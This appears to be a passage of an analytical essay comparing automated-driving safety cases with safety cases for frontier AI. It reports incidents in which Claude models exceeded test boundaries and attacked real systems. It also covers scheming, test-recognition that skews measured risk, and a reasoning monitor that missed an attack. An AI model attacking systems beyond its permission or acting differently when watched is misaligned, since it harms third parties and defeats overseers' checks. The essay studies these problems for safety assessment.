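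They disagree more deeply about evidence. Khlaaf concedes that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns, so formal verification and comprehensive testing don't carry over from conventional software. Khlaaf also leaves estimating the likelihood of failure to future work, which is a large concession because every risk assessment needs a likelihood. This position is very close to what alignment researchers have been saying.

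Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers and a lawyer, try to fit a learned goal into the usual procedure. They list deceptive alignment as a hazardous event, alongside help with weapons of mass destruction. In deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, the covert pursuit of those other aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The remainder is a residual risk that the developer may accept or reduce further.

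An engineer would treat a brake's failure rate in the same way. But unlike a brake, a system that hides its aims might behave better because someone is testing it. Feakins and colleagues reply that people trust an aircraft engine because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did well in tests. This would answer the objection if AI developers knew which training decisions produce which goals, as engine makers know which alloy resists heat, but Khlaaf's concession suggests that they don't.

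Alignment researchers also leave some harms out. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale, and who decides. A system that flatters people until some of them suffer psychological harm would fall below the threshold. ISO 26262 would not cover it either, because nothing has malfunctioned.

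Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people having different machines in mind. Engineers who call the coffee robot far-fetched are usually thinking of something like a robotaxi, which can steer, brake and call for help. Its makers can compare what it perceived with a recording of the street, and it is not realistically going to stop people from switching it off. Ward's second group has in mind systems that can plan, persuade and write code, as do alignment researchers who find a braking test irrelevant.

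That division may not last, because companies have begun to put general-purpose models into machines. Koopman's *Embodied AI Safety* extends the lessons of robotaxis to drones and other machines that act on what they have learned. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson observe that most research on robot safety still deals with poor robustness, deliberate misuse and immediate physical harm. They expect humanoid robots that run on the most capable models to pose risks more like those that alignment researchers study. The maker of such a robot would need to limit how hard its arm can push, and would also need some reason to believe that the robot isn't trying to get around the limit.

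## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models, 2021 to 2026

UL began promoting UL 4600, its driving standard, as an approach to AI safety before the standard was finished. In June 2019 it responded to a request for advice on AI standards from NIST, the US standards institute (UL, 2019). UL wanted those standards to name safety explicitly, because people might otherwise assume that a "trustworthy" system must also be safe. It cited the 2016 list of problems by Amodei and colleagues and the Partnership on AI's safety pillar. It also announced UL 4600 as a structured approach to the safety problems of AI, mainly in vehicles.

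When NIST was preparing a framework for managing the risks of AI in general, UL (2021) offered UL 4600's safety case as a model. Product-safety rules usually set specific requirements, such as a limit on how hot a kettle's handle may get, but UL told NIST that this approach was not practical for autonomous products. It suggested that developers could also write a "privacy case" or a "fairness case". In a privacy case, a hospital might claim that nobody can recover a patient's name from its chatbot's answers, and support the claim with evidence about the training data, the answers and the logs. A fairness case would be harder to start, because people would first have to agree on what is fair. UL had a commercial interest in the idea, since it offered training in UL 4600 and had just launched a verification mark for AI algorithms.

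Error rates are another reason to prefer arguments to fixed rules. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) discusses safety standards for industrial machines, which grade each safety function and prescribe precautions for each grade. The strictest grade allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Machine-learning models for common classification tasks are wrong in between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases, even after many of the usual precautions, which is 10 to 10,000 times too often. Adler and Klaes would rather have engineers argue that the measures they chose for a particular system are enough. For instance, a slower robot or a second sensor might make up for the classifier's mistakes.

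NIST published its framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance and did not build it around a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the NIST framework among its influences. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, but seems to have got that idea from a source other than NIST.

### Borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

In 2024 researchers began to work out what a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model would contain. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first two have rough equivalents in driving. A parking system that cannot exceed 10 km/h can do only limited harm, and a checker that rejects dangerous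 plans is a safeguard. Carmakers seem unlikely to need the other two arguments.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases as a method already common in aviation and nuclear power. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent working inside a company could not leak the company's secrets. It was written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

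OpenAI, too, compares its safety cases with those for aviation and nuclear power. The influence of driving therefore looks mostly indirect, because UL 4600 and the AI research both borrowed from the same older industries. Khlaaf's proposal to give every AI application an operational domain more clearly came from automated driving.

The method also reached OpenAI through the people it hired. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK institute, returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni in October 2026. OpenAI had already dismissed all three. They say they acted within the company's norms, and they worry that the dismissals will make other safety staff afraid to speak to outside experts.

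### A safety case for a training run

A carmaker writes a safety case for a vehicle it wants to put on the road. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea much earlier in development, recommending structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run may continue. An AI agent can do damage while its developers are still training or testing it, as happened that summer when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

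*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the guidelines. The documentation covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors it. When the training team has finished, another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the team must reply. This directly addresses the confirmation bias that Leveson feared. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

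Two of the rules work much like safety performance indicators. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. Cruise, by contrast, kept its fleet running after the San Francisco crash. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

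OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It sets out safeguards, including safety cases, for three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That would be far too slow for a car, but it is probably quick enough to limit the damage from an agent that works for hours.

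### Outsiders with a desk at the laboratory

UL 4600 lets a company use its own staff as assessors and keep the result private. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by inviting outsiders who will publish reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the assessments as "complementing our safety cases".

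According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned and under control. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

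This closely resembles one branch of a safety case. The fourth claim supports the others, because monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so the claim may not hold for later models even if Apollo confirms it this winter.

Transluce's terms are tighter. It announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, including to safety case documentation. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A safety case for a training run concerns a model that OpenAI has not yet released, so this restriction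 covers much of the evidence that would test such a case. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

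The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised, but it is still more than the public gets from an assessment under UL 4600. More importantly, UL 4600's assessor has to examine the whole safety case, whereas each of these four organisations looks at part of OpenAI's work. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. No outsider has the job of deciding whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim that a model is safe enough.

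### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking ability with exercises where a model must find hidden information on another machine. In four incidents, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026 and named Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. It disclosed the fourth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

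Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

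A safety case for these exercises would have relied on the assumption that nothing a model did could affect anyone outside the test. Adler and Klaes illustrate how engineers should treat such an assumption with an infrared camera that can detect factory workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes. The camera's maker has to state this condition, and the factory may have to restrict what people wear. At Anthropic, the equivalent condition was that the test environment have no internet connection. The right indicator would have been the number of connections from that environment to public addresses, with a limit of zero, and the first connection should have stopped the run. OpenAI's automatic stop now does roughly this.

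Anthropic's records contained the signs needed to detect the four incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for public addresses and found all four again. But it did so only after the harm, and the runs had each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The exercises also depended on the models staying within the task. None of the instructions listed the systems a model was allowed to attack, so Anthropic could not have counted violations. With such a list, a monitor could have raised an alarm as soon as a model contacted any other system. The list might also have influenced the model. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

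Anthropic re-ran the Mythos 5 incident from several points with stronger hints that the internet was not simulated, and the model generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped, but apparently by chance, because it continued the attack in most re-runs.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements, and it also blames biased reasoning and recklessness. But it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The false assumption about the network made the harm possible, and the models' behaviour did not provide a reliable second barrier.

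Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Type of monitor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| New live monitors that block actions | Catch this behaviour reliably |
| Hacking filters in Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Filters for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
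| New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the other two |

The last type missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor and the model it was watching failed for the same reason, just as slush can cover two sensors at once. A count of network connections does not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on judging whether the network is real.

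The outside assessment was useful even before it began, because Anthropic staff collecting material for METR in August noticed a set of transcripts with internet access that the company's first scan had missed. METR now has at least eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### No boundary and no kilometres

A test environment is a kind of operational design domain. If Anthropic or OpenAI cuts it off from the internet, the company knows roughly what a model inside it can affect. That makes training and testing a sensible place to start with safety cases.

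The boundary mostly disappears when a company releases the model, because the same model may write software and explain a medical diagnosis. Adler and Klaes already considered this a problem for robots in open work yards, where engineers can hardly foresee every moving object. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each use. That would suit a hospital that buys a chatbot for one purpose, but it is less useful to the developer, who doesn't know what most customers will do with the model.

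The white paper also relied on the human crash rate, for which general-purpose AI has no good equivalent. Even the unit of measurement is unclear. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and its three incidents involved six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and the four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower only because the later search covered far more transcripts.

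Neither figure predicts what a model will do if it faces a similar situation again. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

Kilometres are also an imperfect measure of exposure, but people and automated cars can drive the same roads, and insurers have counted crashes for decades. Nobody has comparable statistics on how often human security testers break into the wrong company, but a developer can compare a model with its predecessor. In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that either model is safe enough, whereas the average driver at least represents a level of risk that society already tolerates.

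### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research writes that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases now require developers to track whether models notice that they are in a test and adjust to it.

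Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real situations of a certain kind, but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

The true rate is more than eight times as high. Running more tests would only give the developer a more precise measurement of the wrong figure. The formulas for test mileage assume that the car drives the same way in a test as it does afterwards, and that assumption fails here.

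Anthropic's incidents suggest that models can behave worse in tests than in real use, as well as better, so a developer can't correct for the difference simply by adding a safety margin. Mythos 5 justified its attack by writing, mistakenly, that nothing around it was real. In the simulated version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the systems had been real, or they might have made the same mistake as Mythos 5. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to the real world.

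Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. This gap resembles Uber's failure to plan for jaywalkers, and Anthropic has closed it in a similar way, by adding the missing scenario. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript for researchers to study, but a future model trained on the transcript may recognise the exercise more easily.

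Records of real use largely avoid this problem, so Apollo's third claim, about models' behaviour inside OpenAI, is especially valuable. But that evidence is available only after the system has had a chance to do harm, as with a fleet of cars.
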